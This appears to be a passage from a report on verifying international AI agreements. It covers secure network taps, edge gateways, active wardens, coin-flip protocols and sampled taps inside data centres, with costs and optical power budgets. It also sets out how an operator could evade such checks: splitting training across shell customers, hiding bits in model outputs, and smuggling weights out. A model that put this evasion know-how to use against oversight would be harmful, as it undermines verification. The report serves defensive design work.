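Features inside the chips would give the clearest view, but a verifier would have to trust chips that its rival may have designed or tampered with. If today's chips proved too insecure, states might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that 4 million H100s, roughly the number of data-centre GPUs that Nvidia shipped in 2023, would cost $120 billion. Taps and sensors would avoid much of this cost because technicians could add them to existing equipment.

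The last three layers need little new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini, so a secret project of that size would have many people who might reveal it. But a state could give the work to a small, carefully vetted team, and AI that automates research would make such a team easier to assemble.

Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", which seems overstated. The tap layer also needs trusted chips to test the declared models and some way to find hidden clusters. The sensor layer needs much the same, so a flaw in either of these could weaken both layers. A single loyal team could also defeat both the whistleblower programme and the interviews. But the layers can strengthen each other, since a state would need engineers to tamper with the taps, and one of them might report it. The paper concludes that states could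 probably circumvent the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress.

### The sampled-tap protocol

The operator may fear that a tap contains spying equipment, and the verifier may fear that the operator will alter it. Baker and colleagues propose that both states use the same design, as simple as possible and open for anyone to inspect. The operator could scan every device, take apart a random few and keep them all off the internet. The verifier could seal the devices in cases that reveal tampering and inspect a random sample.

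The taps log random samples of the data going into and out of the AI chips, including kernels, the small programs that a GPU runs. Inspectors have to make sure that no spare cable or radio link carries data around the taps. If the chips encrypt their traffic, the operator must either give the keys to the secured machines that analyse the samples or turn the encryption off, which could make the data centre less secure.

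The analysis runs on chips that both sides have secured. In one arrangement, the verifier supplies and guards the chips, while the operator controls what information leaves the room. The verifier re-runs some of the kernels to confirm that they do what they appear to do. It then checks whether the samples fit the declared code, which it could do by predicting the traffic from the code or by trying to reconstruct the code from the traffic. Baker and colleagues call this last check "an unsolved problem".

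Collecting samples of a hidden training run is easier than recognising them. If the run produces 1 percent of a cluster's traffic for three months, and the taps keep a million random samples from that period, about 10,000 of them will come from the hidden run. The verifier needs to recognise only a few, but more samples will not help if it cannot tell the hidden run from the declared one. The two can be hard to tell apart because AI programs of all kinds consist largely of the same basic arithmetic, and a careful operator would make the hidden run resemble the declared one.

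### Server links or chip links

Tapping the connections between individual chips, or between a chip and its memory, would give the fullest record. These connections carry terabytes per second. Nvidia's chip-to-chip connection, NVLink, is proprietary, and manufacturers package the memory together with the chip, so adding a tap would require redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre.

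Baker and colleagues expect taps to be easier to add to links between servers, because these links run through network cards and switches that are more modular and have more open specifications. Each link carries around 100 gigabytes per second, enough to fill a 1-terabyte drive in 10 seconds. A link that was always busy would carry 8.6 million gigabytes in a day, and keeping one part in 10,000 would reduce that to about 860 gigabytes.

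Server-level taps would also require fewer devices. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024. Two million chips would need 2 million taps at one per chip, but only 250,000 at one per eight-GPU server.

A tap outside the server provides weaker evidence because it misses everything the server's eight GPUs exchange with each other. The paper therefore suggests that such taps might work better as a supplement to replay, which means re-running recorded work, than as a guarantee on their own.

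Harack and colleagues propose a similar division of labour, pairing their mutually verified data centre with narrow-purpose hardware in the operator's own data centres. The agreement between the two papers is some evidence for this arrangement, but they are not fully independent, because Miles Brundage co-wrote both.

### Recognising training by its traffic

Verifying a simple ban on large training runs might only require telling training from inference (running a finished model), without knowing exactly what each chip computes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) rates the feasibility of several ways to distinguish the two.

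| Method | Feasibility | Time to design and introduce | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count the chips each job uses | Low | Under 1 year | The operator can split a large job |
| Watch traffic between chips in a server | Medium | Under 1 year | Training and inference may look alike |
| Compare power, traffic and other readings with those from approved work | High | Under 2 years | Inspectors need temporary access to the code |
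| Limit bandwidth between groups of chips | High | 1 to 2 years | New training methods may need less bandwidth |

A rating of "high" means that Scher and Thiergart know of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that fewer than 200 experts could probably supply the missing innovation in a year. The ratings assume political will comparable to that behind the US response to the September 11 attacks. Scher and Thiergart have low confidence in most of the ratings and call the assumptions behind them "very optimistic". A method rated "high" may still be easy to evade.

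Heim and colleagues thought that cloud companies could probably tell training from inference with billing records and basic technical data. That is plausible when the cloud company is honest and its customers are unconnected. In an agreement between rival states, one government may control both the cloud company and every customer, so there is "effectively one customer", as Scher and Thiergart put it. The government could divide a 20,000-chip training run into 40 jobs of 500 chips and book each under a different company's name. It could also run the jobs one after another, each continuing from the model the previous one saved.

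The verifier could partly defend against the second trick by requiring every declared training run to start from random values, generated from a number the verifier can use to reproduce them. A job that secretly continued an earlier one would then fail the check.

Taps have an advantage over billing records when the jobs run at the same time. If the 40 jobs are training one model, they have to exchange intermediate results, and a tap between them could record data passing between supposedly unrelated customers. The operator could try to disguise this traffic. Scher and Thiergart think many methods of recognising training would fail if the operator accepted, say, a 20 percent slowdown to make it resemble inference, and a government could tolerate that.

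### Limiting the traffic instead

Scher and Thiergart's preferred method removes most of the guesswork by making large training runs impractically slow. Technicians would arrange the chips in pods of about 128, with fast connections inside each pod and very slow ones between pods. They give 1 megabit per second as an example of a slow connection and 400 gigabits per second as a standard fast one.

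In a common form of training, each pod would work on different data and then exchange gradients, the corrections to the model's internal numbers. Meta's largest Llama 3 model has 405 billion of these numbers, so a full set of gradients at two bytes each is 810 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 16 seconds over the fast connection and 75 days over the slow one. The slow connection can still carry about 31,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of text a second, at four bytes per token, so the pod can keep answering users' questions.

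Loading a new model of that size would also take 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest a physical switch that opens the fast connection periodically, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras could check the switch and the cables without seeing any code. Inspectors might also have to enclose each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could be enough for distributed training.

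The limit would hamper permitted work with images and video, which use much more bandwidth than text. It could also become obsolete. If developers learned to compress gradients a hundredfold, the 75 days would shrink to 18 hours, and exchanging gradients less often could shorten the time further.

Baker and colleagues consider classifying work in this way too coarse to fully achieve any of their four subgoals. A verifier who knows that a pod is running inference still doesn't know which model it runs or whether that model passed a required safety test. For a plain ban on large training runs, bandwidth limits look more practical than taps because they rely mostly on existing equipment and avoid the unsolved problem of matching samples to code. A verifier checking compliance with rules about particular models or data would need the more detailed evidence that taps or replay could provide.

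### Data centres that nobody declared

Taps only monitor data centres where they are installed. If a government helps a company build a data centre in secret, the verifier will miss it even if the taps everywhere else work perfectly. Taps therefore depend on a complete inventory of AI chips, which is why Scher and Thiergart put locating chips before checking their use.

A verifier looking for the buildings is unlikely to be able to tell an AI data centre from an ordinary one in satellite images. Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which would be hard to hide in one place. But an operator could spread them over many sites, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity above 10 megawatts, which is enough for about 7,700 H100s at the same power draw per chip.

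Both papers favor tracking chips from the factory onward. Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier keep checking the locations and owners of a random sample of chips until they are destroyed. This is much easier for new chips than for those already sold. Epoch AI estimates that China has 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, enough for 132 clusters of 5,000 H100s. China could declare them all under an agreement, but US officials could not confirm that from Nvidia's sales records, which would show the chips going to other countries. Because the estimate is so uncertain, a state could declare several hundred thousand chips and still hide enough for a large secret cluster. Timed location checks would not find the hidden chips if their owners kept them offline.

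Another option is hardware that stops working unless it regularly shows that it complies with the agreement. This would make a hidden cluster useless to its owner. But the other state might also be able to shut down legitimate chips, which is what Beijing said it feared from the H20. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

A tap designer can reasonably treat the chip inventory as a separate, largely political problem. Scher and Thiergart rate both a chip registry and a physical count in data centres as highly feasible within a year, given enough political will. But a state would have to let foreign inspectors into its chip factories and let them count the chips in its military data centres, and it might refuse however good the taps were.

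## A tap at the edge of the data centre

Once a state has declared its data centres, a verifier can start with the few cables that connect each one to the outside world. An operator who secretly trains a model will usually want to get it out of the building, and if those cables are the only exit, the model has to pass through them. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting a Secure Gateway Device on these cables. The gateway would hash everything that enters or leaves, so that an inspector could later check the operator's records against the hashes. It would also remove most of the places in the traffic where an operator could hide a message. As of June 2026, the device existed only as a design and a software simulation.

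### Following one packet

Computers send data over a network in packets. Each packet has content, such as part of a question to a chatbot, and headers, which hold the addresses and numbers needed to deliver it. Suppose a customer in Berlin sends a question to a model in the data centre. The question arrives encrypted, and a machine just inside the building decrypts it and passes the readable text to the gateway.

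The packet first reaches an active warden, a device that overwrites any part of the packet that could hide a message and then sends it on. The name comes from a puzzle by the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, in which two prisoners plan an escape in letters that the prison warden reads and, if he is an active warden, also rewrites.

Some header fields, such as the recipient's address, have only one correct value, but the sending computer can choose what to put in others. When a computer in the data centre opens a connection, for example, it picks a port number from about 28,000 possibilities, and that choice alone could carry nearly 15 bits of hidden information. The warden sets some of these fields to zero. It fills others with random numbers, because hackers could hijack a connection whose numbers they can predict. It stores about 200 bytes for each connection so that it can restore the original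 numbers when a reply comes back.

The gaps between packets could carry a message too. The warden therefore collects packets for a short time, for example 10 ms, and sends them on at fixed times. Customers would hardly notice the delay, since a model typically takes 10 to 100 ms to produce each token. The warden also converts the incoming light into bits and sends them on as new light, which removes anything hidden in properties of the original light, such as its polarization.

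Another processor hashes the content of the packets in groups. It leaves out the headers because operators do not normally store them, and nobody could later reproduce a hash that included them. The packets then continue to the server that will answer the question, while the verifier receives only the hash, over a separate fibre. The model's answer takes the same route in the opposite direction.

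The operator has to keep the content, because the verifier can later pick any hash and require the operator to submit the matching data to a secured facility. The verifier can check a random sample instead of every hash. If the operator had falsified 0.1 percent of its records, 3,200 random picks would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one false record.

### How the two sides check each other

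Either side might have tampered with the processors in the gateway. Cankaya points out in *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* that nuclear arms control researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that rival states could both trust. Researchers have also shown that a chip factory can sabotage a circuit by changing only the trace impurities in the silicon, which is almost impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. The gateway therefore uses processors that only one side has to trust, and gives the other side a copy of what those processors send.

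Optical splitters make the copies. In the simplest kind, a manufacturer fuses two strands of glass so that some of the light in one leaks into the other. A splitter has no transistors or software, which makes it far easier to inspect than a chip. Another simple part, an optical isolator, lets light through in only one direction, so whoever receives a copy cannot use the same fibre to interfere with the original.

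The verifier supplies the processor that computes the hashes. A splitter on the processor's output fibre gives the operator a copy of every bit sent to the verifier. The operator has the content being hashed, so it can compute the same hashes and would notice if the processor had sent anything else, such as a customer's question. A dishonest processor might still try to signal through the timing of the hashes, so they pass through a re-timing device that the operator controls. The verifier uses its own splitter to check that this device has not altered the hashes.

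The warden's random numbers need similar care, because whoever chose them could use them to send a message. Cankaya and colleagues have the two sides choose them jointly, with a procedure called a coin flip protocol:

1. Each side picks a long secret number and gives the other side its hash.
2. Once both have the other's hash, they reveal the numbers and check them against the hashes.
3. They combine the numbers bit by bit, writing 0 where the two bits match and 1 where they differ.

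For example, 1011 and 0110 combine to 1101. Neither side can control the result, because each commits to its number before seeing the other's, and the result is random as long as at least one of them chose at random. The two sides prepare large batches of these numbers in advance so that packets do not have to wait, and they use the numbers in strict order. Each side has a device in the gateway that tracks which number comes next and checks the warden's output for it.

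### What a verifier could guess from a hash

Nobody can calculate the content from its hash, but a verifier could guess the content, hash the guess and check whether the hashes match. This would be easy if each hash covered a single token. Language models choose from a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, so the verifier could hash all of them in advance and look up which token produced each hash.

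Cankaya and colleagues calculate how long a group of tokens must be to prevent this. A chip made for mining bitcoin can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ hashes in a month. If only about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, there are 10¹⁸ plausible sequences of six tokens, which the chip could try in a few hours. There are 10²¹ sequences of seven, which would take about two months, and 10³⁰ sequences of ten, which would take more than 100 million years. They therefore recommend sending at least ten tokens in each packet, or hashing many packets together.

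Longer groups also mean the verifier stores fewer hashes, but each check takes more work. If one hash covered a month of traffic, the operator would have to reproduce the whole month to match it. A group of 100 packets is long enough to prevent guessing and short enough to check.

Hashing conceals what customers write, but not necessarily how busy the data centre is. If the gateway sends a hash for every 100 packets, the verifier can see when traffic rises and falls. An operator who considers this confidential could ask for the hashes to be sent in batches at fixed intervals. Cankaya recommends this for a different reason, to stop a dishonest tap from signalling through the timing. The batches would also have to be the same size, because otherwise their size would reveal the volume of traffic.

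### How much traffic, and what the taps would cost

Cankaya (2026), in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, starts from a common building block of AI data centres, a group of 32 servers with 256 Nvidia GPUs. The Chinese company DeepSeek has published figures for how it divides its servers between reading questions and writing answers, and how fast each kind works. At DeepSeek's ratio, 26 of the 32 servers would write answers, each producing about 14,800 tokens per second:

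26 × 14,800 ≈ 385,000 tokens per second

To make the words appear on the customer's screen one at a time, a common format sends each token separately, with labels and punctuation that bring it to about 250 bytes:

385,000 × 250 bytes ≈ 96 megabytes per second ≈ 0.77 gigabits per second (Gb/s)

An ordinary 10 Gb/s network card could monitor this traffic using less than 10 percent of its capacity. A data centre with 200,000 GPUs has about 780 such groups, so their combined traffic would be about 600 Gb/s. That is less than the roughly 800 Gb/s that Baker and colleagues give for a single link between servers *inside* a data centre.

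The estimate assumes that answering text questions dominates the traffic. Cankaya regards it as the minimum for a data centre whose GPUs all answer such questions at full speed, but he had no data on real traffic at a data centre's edge. Generating images could raise the traffic to roughly five times the estimate if the images were sent uncompressed. In his experiments, a fast image model produced about 300 times as much output per GPU-hour as a language model, but the estimate already includes packaging that makes the text about 60 times as large. Training one model across several sites could also add traffic. Sending out a full set of gradients for Meta's largest Llama 3 model (810 gigabytes) every ten seconds would roughly double a data centre's outgoing traffic.

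To allow for such uses, Cankaya prices taps sized for 100 times the estimated traffic, or 60,000 Gb/s. The main component is a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture. One FPGA can hash 400 Gb/s.

| Component | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPGAs | 150 | $5,000 | $750,000 |
| Transceivers, which convert between light and electrical signals | 300 | $450 | $135,000 |
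| All materials | | | $885,000 |

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Colossus One, which is about this size, cost $9.3 billion. The taps would add about 0.01 percent to that cost. This leaves out spare parts, installation and some of the equipment the two sides would need to check each other, but even if these made the taps ten times as expensive, they would add only 0.1 percent. Parts would not be scarce either. At the same ratio, taps for the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents that Cankaya assumes exist worldwide would need about 11,000 FPGAs, and manufacturers probably make millions a year.

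Storing the content would cost more than the taps. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 100,000 GPUs would produce up to 1.26 million terabytes of outgoing text and packaging in a year, enough to fill 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million. An operator could greatly reduce this by storing only the tokens and reconstructing the packaging when needed. The hundredfold safety margin is harmless for the taps but would make storage very expensive. By the same method, a site with 60,000 Gb/s of traffic would need more than €4 billion of drives to store a year's traffic. Its operator would have to store only what it could not regenerate, or get the verifier's permission to delete records after a few days.

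Breakdowns could also be costly, because everything the data centre sells passes through the gateway. At Cankaya's price of $2 per million tokens, a one-hour failure at a site with 200,000 busy GPUs would cost about $2.2 million in revenue, more than twice the price of the taps. He expects taps to be as reliable as the rest of the network, which already contains more complicated equipment, and suggests adding spare hardware.

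### How much could still leak out

Cankaya and colleagues do not claim that the gateway would stop every hidden message. They estimate the capacity of the covert channels that would remain in a data centre with 200,000 GPUs:

| Covert channel | Estimated size | Time to carry out a 1-terabyte (TB) model |
|---|---|---|
| Model outputs | 40 megabits per second | 2.3 days |
| Number of packets sent in each 10 ms | 1.9 kilobits per second on a 100 Gb/s link | About 130 years |
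| Faked hardware failures | About 1 kilobit per day | About 20 million years |

The order of the packets could carry far more information than their number. The warden can fix both order and number, and an operator could then signal mainly by opening and closing connections. The estimate for faked failures starts from the failure rate Meta reported for training Llama 3, which would mean about 96 failures a day at this size, each carrying up to 13 bits.

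Model outputs are by far the largest channel. A verifier checks them by replaying the computation, but GPUs do not always produce exactly the same result twice, because the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. The verifier has to tolerate small deviations, and this leaves room for about 0.1 hidden bits per token. At 2,000 tokens per second for each GPU, the total is

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

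This is a worst case, in which every GPU is answering questions at full speed and the operator controls every answer. At a tenth of the load, getting the 1 TB model out would take 23 days, which might still be quick enough for a government. The 0.1-bit figure comes from an experiment on one mid-sized language model, Qwen3-30B, and could be higher or lower for other models.

The estimate assumes the verifier replays the outputs. Without replay, a token could in theory carry about 17 bits, and the model could be sent out in about 20 minutes. Cleaning up headers and timing therefore achieves little unless the verifier can also check the content.

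In his feasibility note, Cankaya guesses that a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would still leak about 100 bits per second once rules and equipment had restricted its covert channels. The paper's method gives 20 million bits per second for a data centre of that size. The figures most likely differ because Cankaya assumes nearly exact replay. He argues that a verifier who has the inputs and can replay the work can also derive the correct outputs, so the operator could hide information only in things that replay cannot predict, such as temperature readings. The agreement could restrict those.

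If this is the right explanation, 40 megabits per second describes replay with today's tolerance for error, and 100 bits per second is a target for much better replay. The target is demanding because the note assumes that 100,000 GPUs produce about 100 million tokens per second, so one hidden bit per million tokens would reach the limit. Cankaya calls his figures "informed guesses at best" and considers the true capacity the most important unknown in deciding whether taps at the edge are enough by themselves.

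Sending a 1 TB model out at 100 bits per second would take about 2,500 years, but the same channel could carry three to six tokens of text per second, at 16 to 32 bits per token. That is about as fast as people read. Even a kilobit per day is enough for a sentence or two. Cankaya and colleagues think trying to stop every bit is probably futile, and are more worried about secret computations with short results, such as the answer to a research question.

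The gateway also does not restrict covert incoming messages, because customers can write whatever they like and rewriting their questions might make the answers worse. An operator could therefore send in hidden instructions, train a secret model and keep using it inside the building. If replay is good enough, the gateway would make it hard to get the model out, but it would not prevent the training. To detect the training, Cankaya and colleagues would add evidence from other sources, such as taps between the machines inside.

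### Encrypted traffic

Cankaya and colleagues assume that traffic reaches the building encrypted. But Cankaya says in a note that companies usually decrypt customers' traffic at a separate site nearer the customer, so it is often readable by the time it arrives. Practice probably varies between companies. Where decryption happens makes little difference to the gateway, which only has to sit on the readable side of the machine that decrypts the traffic.

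If the traffic stays encrypted all the way to the servers, the gateway can hash the encrypted data. The operator stores the encryption keys and gives them to the secured facility after the connections have ended. The choice of keys could itself hide a message, so Cankaya and colleagues suggest that the two sides generate them with the same coin flip protocol.

The operator can decrypt its records for an inspector only if it has the keys. Nvidia is extending a feature called confidential computing, in which the processors keep the keys secret even from the operator, so that cloud customers do not have to trust it. The agreement might therefore have to require readable traffic on the tapped cables, which would remove some of the customers' protection against a dishonest operator.

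### Guarding the building

The gateway is useful only if data cannot leave by another route. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, proposes ways to close such routes in an existing data centre. It warns that an operator might smuggle data out even if every optical fibre leaving the cluster had a tap. A single overlooked 100 Gb/s cable could carry out a 1 TB model in 80 seconds, or someone could take it out on a drive in a pocket. Inspectors would have to trace the cables, look for hidden transmitters and search people on their way out.

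Servers also give off signals unintentionally. According to Cankaya, the fastest channels demonstrated so far use radio emissions from computer memory, which carried about 1,000 bits per second over 3 metres in a laboratory and about 100 over 7 metres. Sound and heat carry much less data. He considers the risk negligible if the building has basic defences, such as radio jamming. These rates are tiny beside 40 megabits per second, but if better replay reduced the leak through the gateway to 100 bits per second, a radio leak over 7 metres would be just as large.

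The $885,000 does not include any of this protection. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes about five people, and their wages over two years would probably exceed the price of the taps. Guarding is also much more intrusive than hashing, because a state that wants to keep its AI work secret would have to let a rival's inspectors examine the data centre's walls, cables and power supply.

### From stock exchanges to a prototype

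Stock exchanges already use FPGA taps to record trading. Regulators require complete records with precise times, and some traders try to hide what they are doing. Cankaya reports that Deutsche Börse, which runs the main German stock exchange, has disclosed using dozens of these taps. Commercial models can handle 10 to 400 Gb/s. This is good evidence that taps can be fast and reliable enough for the edge of a data centre. It is weaker evidence for the gateway as a whole, because an exchange controls its own network and does not have to convince a hostile government that its taps record traffic accurately.

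Other parts of the design also have precedents. The German company Infodas sells an FPGA network card approved for German, EU and NATO networks up to Secret level, and researchers built an active warden for 100 Gb/s links in 2020. In both cases, one party operates the equipment and trusts it. The gateway adds splitters and coin flips, which are meant to let two rivals use such devices together. Nobody has yet tested these additions in hardware under realistic conditions.

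Cankaya and his co-authors first developed the gateway, under the name "border patrol device", for a research competition on AI governance. Their Python simulation processed about 39 megabits per second, or 5 percent of the estimated traffic of 256 GPUs. The low speed matters little because Python is slow and FPGAs already handle far more. But a simulation cannot show whether real splitters would deliver enough light to every receiver, or whether a skilled attacker could find a channel the designers had overlooked.

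Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months. It could consist of one AI server, one FPGA gateway and one server for checking the records. They also want security specialists to try to defeat it.

Some later work is relevant but does not test the gateway. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes buildings with one-way data links to protect models from foreign spies, and calls for prototypes. The operator of such a building wants to keep the model inside, whereas the gateway has to work even if the operator is trying to get it out. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the electric current supplied to a real GPU, an Nvidia H200, but not its network traffic.

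## Taps between the chips inside a data centre

The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues propose would struggle to stop a secret computation whose result is a sentence or two, because even a tiny leak could carry the result out of the building. But the computation may require thousands of chips to exchange data for weeks. Taps on the east-west cables, which join the machines inside the data centre, could record that exchange even if the result never left the site.

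Most of the traffic between chips consists of tensors, large arrays of numbers that the chips produce as intermediate results. A tensor depends on the model, the data and the stage of the work, so two different computations almost never produce the same one. A verifier who captured a tensor could rerun the declared work up to the point where it was produced and check whether the numbers matched.

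Companies already tap their internal networks to find faults. Niagara Networks' *Visibility Architecture for AI Data Centers* places taps where groups of GPUs connect to each other, but monitors only the packet headers there. A verifier would need the packets' content, which is nearly all of the data, and nobody has yet deployed taps for that purpose.

### The storage network and the compute network

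A data centre's internal traffic runs over two networks. The storage network connects the servers to the disks that hold files, and the compute network connects the GPUs to each other.

A training run reads its dataset from storage and regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model from which it can resume after a fault. A server that answers questions must first load a finished model. Storage taps would therefore show which datasets and models the chips received and when they saved checkpoints. Cankaya points out that these taps could expose an undeclared model, but not the secret use of a declared one.

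The compute network carries gradients during training. When a model is spread over several chips, the network also carries activations, the numbers that one part of the model passes to the next. During inference it may carry pieces of the KV cache, which stores the model's intermediate results for the text processed so far. A single piece can identify a computation on tens of thousands of tokens.

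An operator might avoid the storage network by training a secret model and keeping it only in the chips' memory. The verifier could respond by requiring the operator to wipe that memory from time to time. *Memory Wipes*, by the British hardware company Amodo Design, estimates that this would take about 24 hours for a system with Nvidia's GB200 chips, mainly because disks are slow to write. Leaving out the disks would cut this to an estimated 43 minutes for one tray of chips, but the operator could then hide the model on a disk inside the server.

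The two networks do not always have separate cables. Juniper's *JVD Validation Goals and Scope* describes tests of a data centre with one network for outside traffic, one for the GPUs and one for storage, whereas Nokia offers a design that merges the outside and storage networks. If each kind of traffic has its own cable, the verifier can tell from the cable's position what it should be carrying. On a merged network, the verifier has to sort traffic by its headers, which the operator's software writes.

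### How much light a tap can take

The choice of cable depends mostly on distance. IP Infusion, a maker of network software, recommends copper up to 3 metres, cheap short-range optics up to 50 or 100 metres, and longer-range optics up to 500 metres. Optical links are the easiest to tap, because a splitter can divert some of the light without processing the signal or delaying it noticeably. A 90/10 splitter sends 90 percent of the light to the receiver and 10 percent to the tap.

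The receiver needs a minimum amount of light, and a link's power budget is the most loss it can tolerate. Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB). A 3 dB loss leaves half the light, and a 10 dB loss leaves a tenth. Losses in decibels add up, so engineers can sum the losses from each part of a link to get its total loss.

Take a common 400 Gb/s link over single-mode fibre. According to Corning's *Optical power strength loss?*, the industry standard allows transmitters as weak as 0.51 milliwatts and expects receivers to work with 0.26 milliwatts. The link can therefore lose half its light, or 3.0 dB. Cankaya's figures for the individual parts give this total:

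| Source of loss | Loss (dB) |
|---|---|
| 100 metres of fibre | 0.04 |
| Four connections, 0.35 dB each | 1.40 |
| Diverting 10 percent of the light | 0.46 |
| Imperfections in the splitter | 0.20 |
| Two joints where the splitter meets the cable | 0.10 |
| Total | 2.20 |

This leaves 0.8 dB, which Cankaya would call marginal. Running the cable directly between machines would remove two of the connections and leave 1.5 dB. Commercial parts may have higher losses than his figures. Precision OT's *Test Access Point Datasheet 5.0* lists a maximum loss of 1.2 dB on the main link for a 90/10 splitter, which would leave less than 0.4 dB with four connections.

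Corning's laboratory results are much more encouraging. Its engineers sent 400 Gb/s signals through 250 metres of fibre and a splitter that diverted half the light. In one set of tests, with transceivers from three vendors, the links lost 4.5 to 5.6 dB. Those losses exceed the budget above, yet every link worked with more than 7 dB to spare. The transceivers must therefore have performed far better than the standard requires.

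But Corning sells taps, and a handful of transceivers is too small a sample to show how the worst of 100,000 links would behave. Cankaya cites measurements from Meta's data centres in which some links received much less light than most. He expects even 0.5 dB of extra loss to measurably increase failures across a large site. A brief fault on one link can interrupt a training job running on many GPUs, so he prefers to divert only 5 percent of the light where possible.

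The diverted light also has to be strong enough to read. A typical transmitter sends 1 to 2 milliwatts, so a 90/10 splitter gives the tap about 0.1 to 0.2 milliwatts. Cankaya found a published receiver that needs about 0.11 milliwatts at this speed, slightly more than the weakest of these signals provides. More sensitive detectors, already in mass production for long-distance links, need 0.06 milliwatts. Links at 1.6 terabits per second, which are now coming into use, will be harder to tap, because the best comparable receiver he found for them needs 0.33 milliwatts. Taps on those links would probably have to amplify the light.

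### Multimode fibre and copper

Many short links in data centres use multimode fibre because it works with cheaper lasers. Its glass core is about 50 micrometres wide, compared with 9 for single-mode fibre. Light takes many paths through the wider core and arrives at slightly different times, which blurs the signal. This limits one common type of 400 Gb/s link to 100 metres, even with the data divided among eight parallel lanes.

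Corning lists similar losses for an even split in both types of fibre, 3.7 dB in multimode and 3.5 dB in single-mode. But multimode links have less light to spare, and no suitable amplifier exists for the wavelength they use. Cankaya calculates that the main link could spare only about 5 percent of its light, and then only with direct cabling. The tap would receive too little to read, so he considers passive taps impractical on these links.

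He may be too pessimistic. NEOX Networks' *OM5 Fiber Network TAP* advertises passive multimode taps that work at up to 400 Gb/s and divert at least 30 percent of the light. Corning passed 100 Gb/s signals through a splitter that divides the light evenly and 50 metres of multimode fibre, with at least 4.7 dB to spare. Each lane carried 50 Gb/s, the same as in the 400 Gb/s links that reach 100 metres. These are vendors' claims and a small test, but they are a good reason to measure a data centre's own links before replacing them.

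If the links proved unsuitable, the operator could switch to single-mode fibre and transceivers. Cankaya estimates that this would add about 0.1 percent to the cost of a new data centre, or about 1 percent if technicians had to replace equipment already installed. Only one layer of the network would need the change. The industry is moving to single-mode anyway, because multimode is reaching its limits.

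Copper links are harder to tap than optical ones because there is no way to divert part of an electrical signal as simply as a splitter diverts light. At the highest speeds now in use, the signal can lose up to 45 dB in transit, leaving about one part in 30,000 of its power. Active electronics have to reconstruct the data before anyone can copy it.

Cankaya considers two ways to tap the links between chips. Engineers could add the copying function to the switch chips, where the data already exists in digital form. This would not delay the traffic, but only the switch maker could do it, which for Nvidia's racks means Nvidia. Alternatively, technicians could insert a retimer, a chip that cleans up a weakened signal and re-sends it. Current retimers delay the data by about 60 nanoseconds per pass, and their makers would have to add an output for the copy. He expects either approach to take at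 least a year to reach manufacturing.

### Sampling instead of full capture

If a group of 256 H100s has 256 optical links to other groups, each carrying 400 Gb/s in each direction, the links can together carry 204.8 terabits per second, or 2.2 million terabytes a day. Hashing all of that traffic would take 512 FPGAs at Cankaya's rate of 400 Gb/s each. At $5,000 each, the FPGAs would cost about $2.6 million, for a group worth about $12 million.

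Even then, the hashes would be of little use. To produce the data behind them, the operator would have to store 2.2 million terabytes a day or recompute the tensors exactly, and differences in GPU rounding would often prevent an exact match.

Cankaya therefore proposes to put a splitter on every link but read only one link at a time. An optical circuit switch would receive the diverted light from all 256 links and physically connect one fibre at a time to an FPGA. The link would be chosen at random, so the operator could not predict which one would be read. The tap could store the sampled tensors themselves, so that a later comparison could allow for small rounding errors.

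The operator's software would label every tensor with its job, its type, its layer in the model and, for training, the step that produced it. Without labels, the verifier would have to search through all the intermediate results of a replay to find a match. False labels would not help the operator much, because rerunning the step named on the label would give different numbers.

Suppose a hidden training run keeps 4 of the 256 links busy and the switch picks a new link every second. After 200 seconds, the chance that it has read at least one of the four is about 96 percent. If the hidden work lasts only 10 seconds, the chance is about 15 percent. Random sampling therefore suits training runs that last for weeks, provided the verifier can recognise what it has captured, but it would miss most short computations.

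Even sampling one part in 10,000, Cankaya's example rate, would produce about 20 Gb/s for the group at full load, or 221 terabytes a day. The verifier would have to check and delete the samples quickly or take fewer of them.

Storage traffic is easier to record in full because it comes in bursts. Cankaya assumes, based on figures from DeepSeek, that storage links average about 6 percent of their capacity. Several groups of servers could share hashing equipment if the operator avoided loading models onto all of them at once. The operator would have to keep the hashed files, but it usually keeps datasets and checkpoints anyway, and it could delete the rest after the verifier's check.

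### Cost and supply

Cankaya's cost estimates cover materials and leave out the guards and inspections needed to stop traffic from going around the taps.

| Where the taps are | What they could reveal | Share of facility cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storage network | Datasets read, models loaded and saved | 0.3 to 0.5% |
| Optical compute links between groups of servers | Mainly gradients | About 0.2% |
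| Optical compute links within a group | Also activations and KV caches | Up to 1.5% |

The FPGAs and receivers for the storage taps would cost $35,000 to $60,000 for one 256-GPU group. Replacing multimode transceivers on one layer of the storage network would add about $40,000 and bring the share to 0.6–0.8 percent. The compute taps between groups would cost about $25,000 per group, roughly half of it for the optical circuit switch.

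At xAI's Colossus One, which cost about $9.3 billion, these shares come to $28–47 million for storage and $19–140 million for the compute network. These amounts are modest for such a site but far more than the $885,000 of materials at its edge.

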